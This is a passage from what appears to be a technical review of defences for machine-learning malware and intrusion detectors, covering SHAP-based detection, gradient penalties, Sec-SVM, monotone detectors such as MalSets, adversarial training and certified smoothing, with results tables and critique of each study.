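At the lower setting, AmI caught every successful attack because it flagged nearly every picture, including 92% of the correctly recognised faces. Ma and Ye count these as false alarms (last column). The faces came from failed attacks, so the rate for untouched photographs may differ, but a detector with this many false alarms is unlikely to be usable.

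In all 1,320 detections in the bottom row, both networks were wrong but named different people. That can't happen in a malware detector with only two possible verdicts. If both versions of such a detector are wrong about a malicious file, they both label it harmless, so a check for disagreement won't flag it. A malware version of AmI would therefore lose one of the ways the original catches attacks.

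### SHAP signatures

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, train a second network to recognise altered pictures by their SHAP values. They compute these values for the neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of for the pixels. Their classifier of everyday objects has 64 neurons in that layer and ten possible answers, so each picture gets a "signature" of 640 SHAP values.

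The second network achieved an AUC of 0.966 on everyday objects and 0.967 on handwritten digits. The results were about the same when Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on that type. This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to the attacks it has seen, but all of those attacks were designed to fool the original classifier, not the second network.

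Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, and nobody seems to have published one against their detector since. They note that such an attack is not trivial because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable, so the attacker can't simply follow its gradient. But Carlini attacked AmI without using the defence's gradient. He only needed to learn whether a picture had passed, and the same approach could be tried on SHAP signatures.

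Other detectors also use attributions. *ML-LOO* (2019) measures how much the attributions within a picture differ. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) hides the features with the highest attributions and checks whether the model's answer changes. It argues that an attacker would have to fool the model and the attribution together, and reports that four well-known attacks failed to do so, but those attacks were designed to fool only the model. The attack by Zhang and colleagues from the previous section controls both the answer and the heat map, and *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) notes that it can evade detectors that look for unusual attributions.

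### Fingerprints of network traffic

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, apply this idea to security data. Their intrusion detector uses 39 features of traffic from household and industrial devices. They compute SHAP values for unaltered traffic and use them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that someone has altered the traffic.

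The defence was tested against three attacks. FGSM changes all features in one step, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. PGD takes many smaller steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reverses the classifier's decision. The comparison model was an autoencoder that also used adversarial training, which means training on altered examples.

| Test, with 10,000 samples each | Errors with SHAP fingerprints | Errors of the comparison model |
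| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered samples flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM samples missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD samples missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool samples missed | 96 | 3,351 |

These are excellent results, but Sharma and colleagues tested only attacks aimed at the classifier. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, but none of the attacks also tried to keep the fingerprint normal. The attacks also changed only feature values, not the traffic itself. The features include packet totals, averages and maximums, which constrain one another, so some altered records may describe traffic that couldn't exist. Such records would be easier to spot than a real attack.

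The training data is also a problem, because the method section describes collecting fingerprints only from malicious traffic. SHAP values add up to the difference between the classifier's score and its average score, so if an attack changes a verdict from malicious to harmless, the fingerprint has to change too. If the unaltered test samples were also all malicious, the autoencoder may be detecting little more than the changed verdict. It might also flag genuinely harmless traffic, which gets the same verdict.

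The paper's table of SHAP values probably contains an error. It lists identical figures for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, which two different attacks are very unlikely to produce.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A designer who knows that certain features are misleading can discourage the model from using them during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

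L = Σₙₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers, where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small. The middle term contains the explanation, which is a gradient. The designer sets Aₙ_d to 1 if feature d shouldn't matter for example n and to 0 otherwise, so the loss rises whenever the model's output is sensitive to a marked feature. In a PDF detector, for example, a designer could mark the number of fonts.

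Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the digit, while in the test pictures it was random. A network that scored 96% on the normal digits scored 55% on this test, because it had learned to rely on the patch. When they marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the normal level.

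Another test combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that either set could be used to predict the label. Accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% without the flower measurements in the test data. A network trained with a penalty on those measurements did about equally well with and without them.

Neither test involved an attacker. Ross and colleagues only suggest that the method might help against evasion. The penalty also has a gap that matters for a detector with two classes. If the probability of malice p is the usual logistic function of a score s, the slope in the middle term works out as

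∂/∂x (log p + log(1 − p)) = (1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x

This is zero at p = 0.5, however sensitive the score is to the marked feature. The penalty is therefore weakest near the decision boundary, which malware has to cross to evade detection. This weakness matters less in a linear detector, because each feature has the same weight everywhere and the penalty on clear-cut examples shrinks that weight.

### Penalising every gradient

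Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalise sensitivity to all features, so nobody has to mark the misleading ones. If H is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, training minimises

H(y, ŷ) + λ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖²

This could plausibly help against attacks because gradient explanations and gradient attacks use the same information. Liu and colleagues point out that if f_c is the probability of the correct class c, the gradient that FGSM follows is −(1/f_c)∇f_c, which points in exactly the opposite direction to ∇f_c, the gradient that explains the answer. Making either gradient smaller therefore limits both.

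On three datasets of digit and letter images, the penalised networks resisted images altered to fool other networks. But Ross and Doshi-Velez write that their networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", in which the attacker has the parameters. Images altered to fool a penalised network also fooled all the others, so an attacker without the parameters could train a penalised network as a substitute.

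They also asked 11 people to judge altered pictures. On one set of digits, participants thought 16.4% of the pictures made to fool the penalised network looked most like the wrong digit, compared with 2.0% of those made to fool an ordinary network. Ross and Doshi-Velez take this as a sign that the penalised network's mistakes make more sense to people. The study was a small pilot, and the difference in how reasonable the mistakes seemed did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

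Input gradient regularization did better in later tests. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) used attacks that don't need gradients, to check that the penalty hadn't just hidden the gradient from the attacker. Adversarial training was only about five percentage points more robust and took over twice as long.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested the approach on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with full access to the network. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network still classified correctly. The limits apply to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

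| Training | Unaltered | Changes up to 1/255 | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

This is the strongest result for any defence in this section. The penalty adds no separate detector for an attacker to evade, so an attack with full access to the network tests the whole defence. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalty works with smooth activation functions and fails with ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly. This may help explain why some earlier results were weaker.

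The result is harder to apply to malware. The penalty keeps the score nearly flat around each training example, but adding a permission changes a feature from 0 to 1, and the score can still drop steeply between those values. It also isn't clear that the result is due to interpretability, because the penalty limits a quantity that explanations use but can be applied without looking at an explanation.

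### Removing a fault and retraining

In a direct repair, a designer uses the explanation to decide which feature or part of the data is at fault, removes it and retrains the detector. Testing whether this stops attackers requires attacking the detector before and after the repair. Some recent papers combine explanations with robustness but don't use the explanations for the repair. *Adversarially Robust and Interpretable Magecart Malware Detection* (2025) studies detectors for scripts that steal card details from online shops. It hardens the detectors by adding examples from five attack methods to the training data, then uses SHAP to explain their decisions, so any gain in robustness doesn't come from SHAP.

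*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) uses SHAP to select features. The system builds on an earlier malware study that reduced 55 measurements of a computer's memory to 13, keeping those that were informative about the label and had a large influence on the model. Neither criterion measures how hard a feature is to fake, so this kind of selection could discard a feature that is hard to fake and keep an easier one.

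The earlier study also shows why gains on new data and gains against attackers need to be tested separately. According to Nti, random forests and boosted trees were best at recognising malware families missing from the training data, while convolutional networks were more stable against gradient-based changes to the features. A designer who tested only one of these could choose the wrong model for the other.

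The training penalties show the same split. Marking the grey patches raised accuracy on the new digits from 55% to about 96%, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy against someone who alters the digits themselves. The gradient penalty on ImageNet raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0 to 52% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by six points.

### Why a repaired detector may still be easy to evade

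Ross and colleagues showed one way a repair can fail, although they meant it as a useful property of their method. They made small coloured pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the top pixels and remained accurate.

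They then automated the process, repeatedly training a new network that was penalised for using the features the previous ones had relied on most. On the digits with grey patches, the first repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last one, some networks had started using the patches again. Ross and colleagues attribute the variety of equally accurate models to redundancy in real data.

Redundant features can also make a failed repair look successful. Suppose a designer notices that attackers can evade the five-feature Android detector by adding the game graphics library and a settings screen. The designer removes the graphics library from the features and retrains. But harmless games that contain this library also contain a sound library. The old detector ignored the sound library, but the new one gives it the weight the graphics library had, −0.9. As before, a score of zero or more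 means malware.

| Version of the malicious app | Score before the repair | Score after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With the graphics library and settings screen | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| With the sound library and settings screen | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The new detector takes exactly as many changes to evade as the old one, because an attacker who examines it can add the other library. Its ordinary accuracy is also the same. The repair still appears to work if the designer tests the new detector with the old evasive app, whose score has risen from −0.1 to 0.8.

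The designer may not see the substitute in advance. The old detector gave the sound library no weight, so a faithful explanation of that detector would have left the library out. Conditional SHAP might have included the library, but only with the reduced credit that Mohseni and colleagues derived for redundant features.

A fair test of a repair has to search for new evasive apps against the retrained detector, instead of reusing apps that evaded the old one. The comparison detector, repaired without explanations, should lose the same number of features, because an improvement might come from leaving the attacker fewer features to exploit. If attackers keep finding substitutes for the removed features, removing those one at a time may be less effective than limiting how much any feature can lower the score, for example with bounded weights or a monotone classifier.

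## Detectors trained to limit their reliance on easily changed features

A linear detector tends to concentrate its weight on a few features, so an attacker needs to change only a few to evade it. A designer can limit how much any single feature lowers the score without knowing which feature an attacker will use. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) did this for Drebin in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* Their version, Sec-SVM, is trained to spread its weight across more features.

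### Sec-SVM: a bound on every weight

Sec-SVM solves the training problem of an ordinary linear support vector machine, with one added condition:

minimise ½ Σₖ wₖ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

Here yᵢ is 1 for a malicious app and −1 for a harmless one. The first sum keeps the weights small, which widens the margin between the classes. The second penalises every training app that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two sums. The last line, which is new, keeps each weight between a lower bound lₖ and an upper bound uₖ. After each training step, Pierazzi and colleagues cut back any weight that exceeded the bound.

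Suppose the designer of the five-feature Android detector limits every weight to between −0.3 and 0.3, and retraining moves the bias from −0.5 to −0.1. The weights become 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. As before, the detector flags any app that scores zero or more.

| App | Original score | Score with capped weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The malicious app | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| The same app with the graphics library | 0.6 | 0.4 |
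| The same app with the graphics library and settings screen | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| A harmless app with only the internet permission | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The two additions that used to get the malware past the detector are no longer enough. The bottom row shows a possible drawback, because the detector now raises a false alarm on an app it used to accept.

Evasion is still possible with the cap. If the detector had a third harmless-looking feature with a weight of −0.3, adding it would lower the malware's score to −0.2. In general, if no addition can lower the score by more than u, the attacker needs more than f(x)/u additions. Here, 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, so the attacker needs at least three.

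In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector cut Drebin's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. The attacker had to change 15 to cause the same drop in Sec-SVM. They describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although 15 is 7.5 times two. In a later test, Melis and colleagues found that attackers had to add more than 20 features on average to evade Sec-SVM. It detected slightly less unaltered malware than the other detectors did.

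### Whether even explanations indicate robustness

If spreading the weights makes a linear detector harder to evade, explanations that spread importance evenly across features might be a sign of robustness in other detectors too. Designers could then compare detectors' robustness without running attacks, which can take hundreds of thousands of computations for a nonlinear model. Melis and colleagues tested this idea in a 2020 study.

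The experiments used five detectors trained on Drebin's features: an ordinary linear support vector machine (SVM), Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and an SVM with a curved boundary. The two datasets were the apps from 2010–2012 that Drebin's designers had collected and Tesseract, a newer set of 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014–2016. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and could add features to an app but not remove them.

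Their robustness measure starts from ℓᵢ, the detector's loss on altered app i after the attacker has added up to ε features:

R(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ)

An app contributes 1 if the detector still classifies it correctly with zero loss, and almost 0 if the detector gets it badly wrong. The final score is the average of R(ε) over different values of ε.

For evenness, they sorted an app's m attributions r by size, ignoring signs, and calculated the share F(k) that the largest k attributions make up. The two measures are

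E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · (m − Σₖ F(k))

E₂ = (1/m) · Σⱼ|rⱼ| / maxⱼ|rⱼ|

E₁ and E₂ both equal 1 when all attributions are the same size. In the original five-feature detector, the attributions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. They give F values of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so E₁ = 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The attributions sum to 2.0, so E₂ = 2.0/3 ≈ 0.67. Capping the weights changes the attributions to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which raises E₁ to 0.875 and E₂ to 0.89.

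The table shows the correlation between E₁ and robustness across malicious apps, calculated separately for each detector. For the four linear detectors, integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same result.

| Detector | Integrated gradients, older apps | Integrated gradients, newer apps | Plain gradient, older apps | Plain gradient, newer apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 | Undefined | Undefined |
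| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 | Undefined | Undefined |
| SVM with curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.04 | −0.78 |

The plain gradient of a linear detector is the same for every app, so its evenness can't correlate with robustness. For the curved SVM, the plain gradient's evenness was unrelated to robustness on the older apps, and on the newer ones the correlation was in the opposite direction from the one expected. With E₂ instead of E₁, the correlation on the older apps was 0.72, so the result also depends on the measure of evenness. Melis and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is unreliable for this purpose and that evenness under the other two methods is strongly linked to robustness. Ridge regression on the newer apps is an exception, since its correlation of 0.18 isn't statistically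 significant.

These correlations show which apps are hard to disguise from a given detector, but not which detector a designer should choose. For a linear detector, they can also be explained largely without evenness. The most harmless-looking features are the same for every app, so adding a given number of them lowers almost every score by the same amount. In the original five-feature detector, adding both harmless features always subtracts 1.6, and malware that lacks them stays flagged only if it starts at 1.6 or more. Robustness therefore depends almost entirely on the starting score, which the designer already has, and evenness can predict robustness only by being correlated with that score.

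Two of the apps that Melis and colleagues describe in detail also fit the theory poorly, because the one with the less even explanation was harder to disguise. A member of the FakeInstaller family, with an E₁ of 73%, needed at least 31 additions to evade Sec-SVM, while a member of the Plankton family, with an E₁ of 63%, needed at least 39.

Melis and colleagues also compared the detectors with one another and found that those whose explanations were, on average, more even kept a higher detection rate under attack. This comparison is closer to what a designer needs to know, but it covered only five detectors, one of which Demontis and colleagues had built specifically to have even weights. A correlation among so few detectors is weak evidence that evenness causes robustness, or that it could be used to identify the most robust of several neural networks.

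Spreading weight evenly also doesn't account for how easily an attacker can change each feature. Six of Sec-SVM's ten most important features for the FakeInstaller app were names of its components, such as "Checker" and "Notificator". The malware's author chose those names and could choose others. Spreading weight onto them helps against an attacker who only adds features, but it gives an attacker who renames components more useful features to change.

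### Transplanting code from harmless apps

Counting changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort if one edit can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues exploited this to attack Sec-SVM. They cut self-contained pieces of code out of harmless apps, recorded which features each piece brought with it, and transplanted pieces into malware until the detector classified it as harmless. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that this produced an evasive version of every malicious app in all four configurations of the study. Pierazzi and colleagues had Demontis and colleagues confirm their implementation of Sec-SVM, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the result.

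In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with several attacks that all used the same stock of transplantable code. The attackers saw only the detector's verdicts and had 20 queries per app. They first practised on a substitute detector of the same type, trained on different apps. The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection, averaged over three sets of features.

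| Attack | Linear SVM | Sec-SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of code | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| APG (the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues) | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% |

The bound on the weights stopped about a fifth of the malware from evading detection when the attacker added randomly chosen code. It made almost no difference against the two best attacks, APG and REPLICANT. APG adds whichever piece of code lowers the substitute's score the most. REPLICANT learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, which piece to add next and when to submit the app.

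### Giving more weight to conserved features

Sec-SVM can be trained with a different bound on each feature's weight, so a designer could allow large weights on conserved features, which malware needs in order to work. In the five-feature detector, the permission to send text messages is nearly a conserved feature, while the call that sends them is easier to hide.

Suppose an attacker hides the call and adds both harmless features. With all weights capped at 0.3, the score falls to 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the malware passes. If the permission keeps its original weight of 0.8 and the other weights stay capped, the score starts at 1.2 and falls to 0.3, so the detector still flags the malware. The larger weight also makes false alarms on legitimate messaging apps more likely.

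The weights don't show which features are conserved, meaning that the malware needs them to do harm. To find out, a designer has to remove a feature from real malware and run the result in a sandbox to see whether it still works. Knowledge of the file format can reduce the number of features to test. When Demontis and colleagues disguised malware with the commercial tool DexGuard, Drebin still detected it well because DexGuard doesn't alter the features in the manifest, such as permissions.

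The best evidence that conserved features help in practice comes from Tong and colleagues, who made PDF detectors more robust by retraining them, as described earlier. The improvement depended on a list of conserved features that did not come from any explanation of the detector.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A linear detector becomes a monotone classifier if its designer sets the lower bound lₖ to zero for every feature. No weight can then be negative, so adding features can never lower the score. In the five-feature detector, the graphics library and the settings screen would each get a weight of zero. If the other weights and the bias of −0.5 stayed the same, the malware would score 1.5 no matter which features the attacker added.

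However, the monotone detector can no longer use any evidence that an app is harmless. A legitimate messaging app might have all five features, which would give it a score of −0.1 under the original detector and 1.5 under the monotone one. The malware has the same features after the attacker's two additions, so any detector that catches the disguised malware from these features must also flag the messaging app.

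Herzog and colleagues cite several measurements of how much these limits reduce detection. In 2018, Incer and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees on Windows programs, and the detection rate dropped by about 13%. Other researchers required non-negative weights, which ended evasion of linear models and nearly ended evasion of a neural network.

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, reduces the cost. They start from a neural network for Drebin's features called DeepDrebin. Its first layer gives every feature a list of 200 positive or negative numbers and adds up the lists of all the features in an app. An added feature with negative numbers can therefore cancel out signs of malice. MalSets replaces the sum with a maximum and works in four steps:

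1. A general-purpose language model turns each feature string *s*, such as the name of a permission, into a list of 3,072 numbers, e(s).
2. A small neural network φ turns that list into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, or channels, MalSets keeps only the largest value that any feature in the app produced.
4. A final layer multiplies the 200 results by weights that can't be negative and adds them up.

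In symbols, for an app with the set of features S:

rⱼ(S) = max over s in S of φⱼ(e(s))

f(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ(S) + b, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

An added feature can only raise a channel's maximum or leave it unchanged. The final layer never lowers the score when a channel value rises, so f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) for any set of added features o. This approach is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a collection counts as positive if at least one of its members is positive.

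The first step is important for accuracy because it lets MalSets process any string, including ones that first appear after training. Most detectors in this family use only the 10,000 strings that their designers selected from the training data, which cover a median of 28% of an app's strings. Wider coverage particularly helps a monotone detector, which can't separate a malicious app from a harmless one if the harmless app contains every feature the detector recognizes in the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% when the detector reads every string.

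### How MalSets compares

Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on Google Play apps from 2021. Each month, they retrained each detector on the 400 new apps whose classifications were least certain, using correct labels to simulate review by analysts. The test period ran from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could transplant up to 100 pieces of code into each malicious app. The table shows the results for APG with full access to the detector, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

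| Detector | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that APG got past the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 100% |
| Drebin with non-negative weights | 23.6 | 0% |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone final layer | 48.1 | 96.5% |
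| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly measures how much the constraint lowers detection performance. MalSets has an F1 score a fifth lower than its unconstrained version, but it still outperforms most of the ordinary detectors, including some that APG always evades. All the F1 scores are low by the standards of earlier studies, partly because only about one app in ten is malicious and the apps keep changing after 2021.

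In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the monthly retraining included the altered apps. The unconstrained version recovered to an F1 score of 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. Its score was only 30.3 if the attacker also made the detector confident enough in its wrong verdict that an analyst was unlikely to check the app. The monotone layer therefore raised the F1 score by 2 to 8 points when every malicious app was under attack and lowered it by 10 points when none was. A designer who expects few attacks, and has analysts to label the ones that occur, might reasonably leave the layer out, although the attack succeeds against the unconstrained version almost every time before retraining.

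Explanations had a small part in the design. Herzog and colleagues calculated the average gradient of the score for each of the network's internal channels to see which channels counted towards malice and which towards harmlessness. In DeepDrebin, attacks cut the share of apps in which a typical malice channel was active from 28% to 13%. With the maximum in place of the sum, attacks left that share unchanged but raised the share for a typical harmlessness channel from 63% to 71%, and APG still succeeded almost every time. The remaining weakness was therefore in the final layer, and making that layer monotone removed it. Herzog and colleagues could have reached the same conclusion from the formula for the score.

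Applying the non-negativity constraint only to DeepDrebin's output layer reduced its F1 score to 17.5, and the APG attack still evaded it every time.

### Attacks that remain against monotone detectors

The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker can still remove or hide features that raise the malware's score, and Herzog and colleagues don't test such attacks. Conserved features, which every working version of the malware must keep, limit how much this can lower the score. If C is the set of these features, a monotone detector gives every working version a score of at least f(C). In the monotone five-feature detector, the permission to send text messages scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by itself, so hiding everything else wouldn't evade detection. If the malware could work without the permission, this protection would disappear.

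Attackers can also poison the training data. If they add features typical of malware to harmless apps, a monotone detector trained on them could learn to ignore these features. Herzog and colleagues name this as a possible attack on MalSets.

The guarantee also requires that adding content to a file only adds features. This is true of Drebin's features, which record the presence of strings. Windows detectors often also measure byte frequencies, and inserting bytes lowers the relative frequency of others. A detector that is monotone in such features therefore offers no guarantee against an attacker who inserts content.

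### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't require the designer to understand the detector at all. The designer attacks the detector, adds the successful evasions to the training data with the correct label, retrains and repeats. In mathematical terms, training minimises the loss under the worst permitted change to each example:

min over φ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_φ(x′), y) ]

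Here φ stands for the detector's parameters, L is the loss, y is the correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of changes that the simulated attacker may make to x. McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of finding the worst change, APG and REPLICANT. They hardened seven Android detectors with each attack for 15 rounds, then tested all of them against both attacks, which had full access to the detectors. The table shows how much malware got past some of these detectors.

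| Detector | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked with REPLICANT | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked with APG | Hardened with APG, attacked with REPLICANT | Hardened with APG, attacked with APG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| HCC, a neural network | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
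| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training with REPLICANT also protected detectors against APG, which wasn't used in their training, although HCC remained easy to evade. Training with APG protected detectors much less against REPLICANT. The random forest showed this most clearly, becoming resistant to APG but remaining defenseless against REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG always picks the piece of code with the largest immediate effect, so its evasions reuse the same few pieces, while REPLICANT's training tries many different sequences.

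Repairs based on explanations could have the same problem. A designer who fixes the features at the top of an attribution list is also choosing those with the largest effects on the current detector, and may leave other ways to evade it. McFadden and colleagues didn't test such repairs, but their result is a reason to check any repaired detector with an attack that searches more widely.

Sec-SVM's bounds on the weights halved evasion when the designer trained with APG but made little difference when the designer trained with REPLICANT. Such bounds may therefore be most useful to a designer who lacks a strong attack to train with.

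Even the best average in the table leaves about 10% of the malware undetected, whereas a monotone detector blocks all attacks that only add features. In adversarial training, the simulated attacker can use any edit the designer can automate, including removals, but the protection is limited to what the designer simulated. Robustness declined when McFadden and colleagues gave attackers code held back from training. Ordinary monthly retraining on new apps also reduced robustness, and they had to modify the retraining to preserve it.

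Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its benchmark of Windows malware detectors partly for this reason. The fastest published method for detectors that read raw bytes took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 programs.

### Certified smoothing

Certified smoothing also doesn't use explanations, and it aims for a mathematical guarantee. The detector classifies many partial or randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change below a certain size would overturn it. Some versions alter or delete random bytes. Others cut the file into chunks and classify each chunk separately before the vote, so an attacker who changes only a few chunks can't change the result.

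Ponte and colleagues compared 30 Windows detectors, including six smoothed versions of each of four neural networks that read raw bytes. They altered 5,000 programs with three kinds of attack that change parts of the header or insert up to several megabytes of content. Their robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes, scaled so that 1 is perfect.

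| Network | Robustness without smoothing | Robustness of its six smoothed versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

Smoothing made the most robust network considerably worse and gave the weakest ones only a little protection. Ponte and colleagues suspect that the cause is GAMMA, an attack that copies sections of legitimate programs into malware. Many of the chunks or partial copies then contain mostly harmless code and outvote the rest. These results don't contradict smoothing's mathematical guarantee, which covers only changes up to a limited size.

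The true results for smoothing may be worse than these, because the researchers tested the smoothed detectors only on files altered to evade other detectors. Attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computation. The researchers also didn't measure how large a change each detector could provably withstand. BBDnn leads partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file and so misses much of the inserted content.

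Boosted trees using EMBER's expert-designed features had the highest robustness score, 0.80. Ponte and colleagues see this as evidence that knowledge of the file format still matters. But this was the only detector of its kind in the benchmark, so the comparison can't show which part of its design made it robust.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from smoothing EMBER's features instead of the bytes. The method divides the 2,381 features into groups of about 50 and makes 50 copies of a file's features. In each copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds random noise to some of the remaining features. The detector classifies every copy and takes the majority verdict.

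The researchers tested the ordinary and smoothed detectors on malware rewritten by PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's machine code but keeps its function. The ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one 99.86%, so rewriting alone rarely evaded either. The difference grew when the researchers also added random noise. With noise in 10% of the feature groups, the ordinary detector caught 94.77% and the smoothed one 99.86%. With noise in 40% of the groups, they caught 84.14% and 99.60%. However, the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and the study did not test it against an attacker who chose changes to evade it.

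The guarantee itself is also doubtful. If p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that vote for the winning verdict, Giri and colleagues calculate the size of change that the detector can withstand as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In their example, 90 of 100 copies agree, p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives R ≈ 0.23. The proof behind this formula assumes normally distributed noise on every feature, but their method adds noise to only a small share of the features and zeroes others. Even if the figure were valid, it would offer little protection. Many of EMBER's features are counts, and unless the designer rescales them, increasing a single count by one already exceeds 0.23.

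### Robust training and readable gradients

Robust training may also make a model easier to interpret. Researchers working with images have found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the outlines of objects, while those of ordinary networks look more like noise. A plausible reason is that a network can't resist small changes to the pixels if it relies on faint patterns that people don't notice. The readable gradients resulted from training for robustness, so these findings don't show that a model chosen for its readable explanations would be robust. The research also concerns images, where people can see whether a gradient resembles the object.

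For malware detectors, robustness can make explanations harder to use. In the FakeInstaller example from Melis and colleagues, the ten most important features account for 62% of the total attribution in the SVM with a curved boundary but only 34% in Sec-SVM. For the Plankton app, Sec-SVM's top ten account for no more than about 9%, split equally among them. Warnecke and colleagues count sparse explanations as better, but an explanation can't be both short and reasonably complete when the detector spreads its decision over hundreds of features.

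## Evidence from analysts and from detectors in use

Researchers design most explanations for the analysts who handle a detector's alerts. Analysts and their managers also help choose which detectors an organisation buys, so their priorities probably affect how much effort vendors put into robustness.

### What practitioners look for in a detector

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, researchers, developers, analysts and one penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. The interviewers asked which tools they used, how machine-learning detectors compared with hand-written rules, and whether explanations would help.

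Ten participants named accuracy under normal conditions as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named ease of use. Only four named robustness against attackers, the fewest for any of the five properties mentioned. The figures count only who raised each topic in a loosely structured conversation, so the other 14 may still have considered robustness important. Mink and colleagues don't generalise from such a small group.

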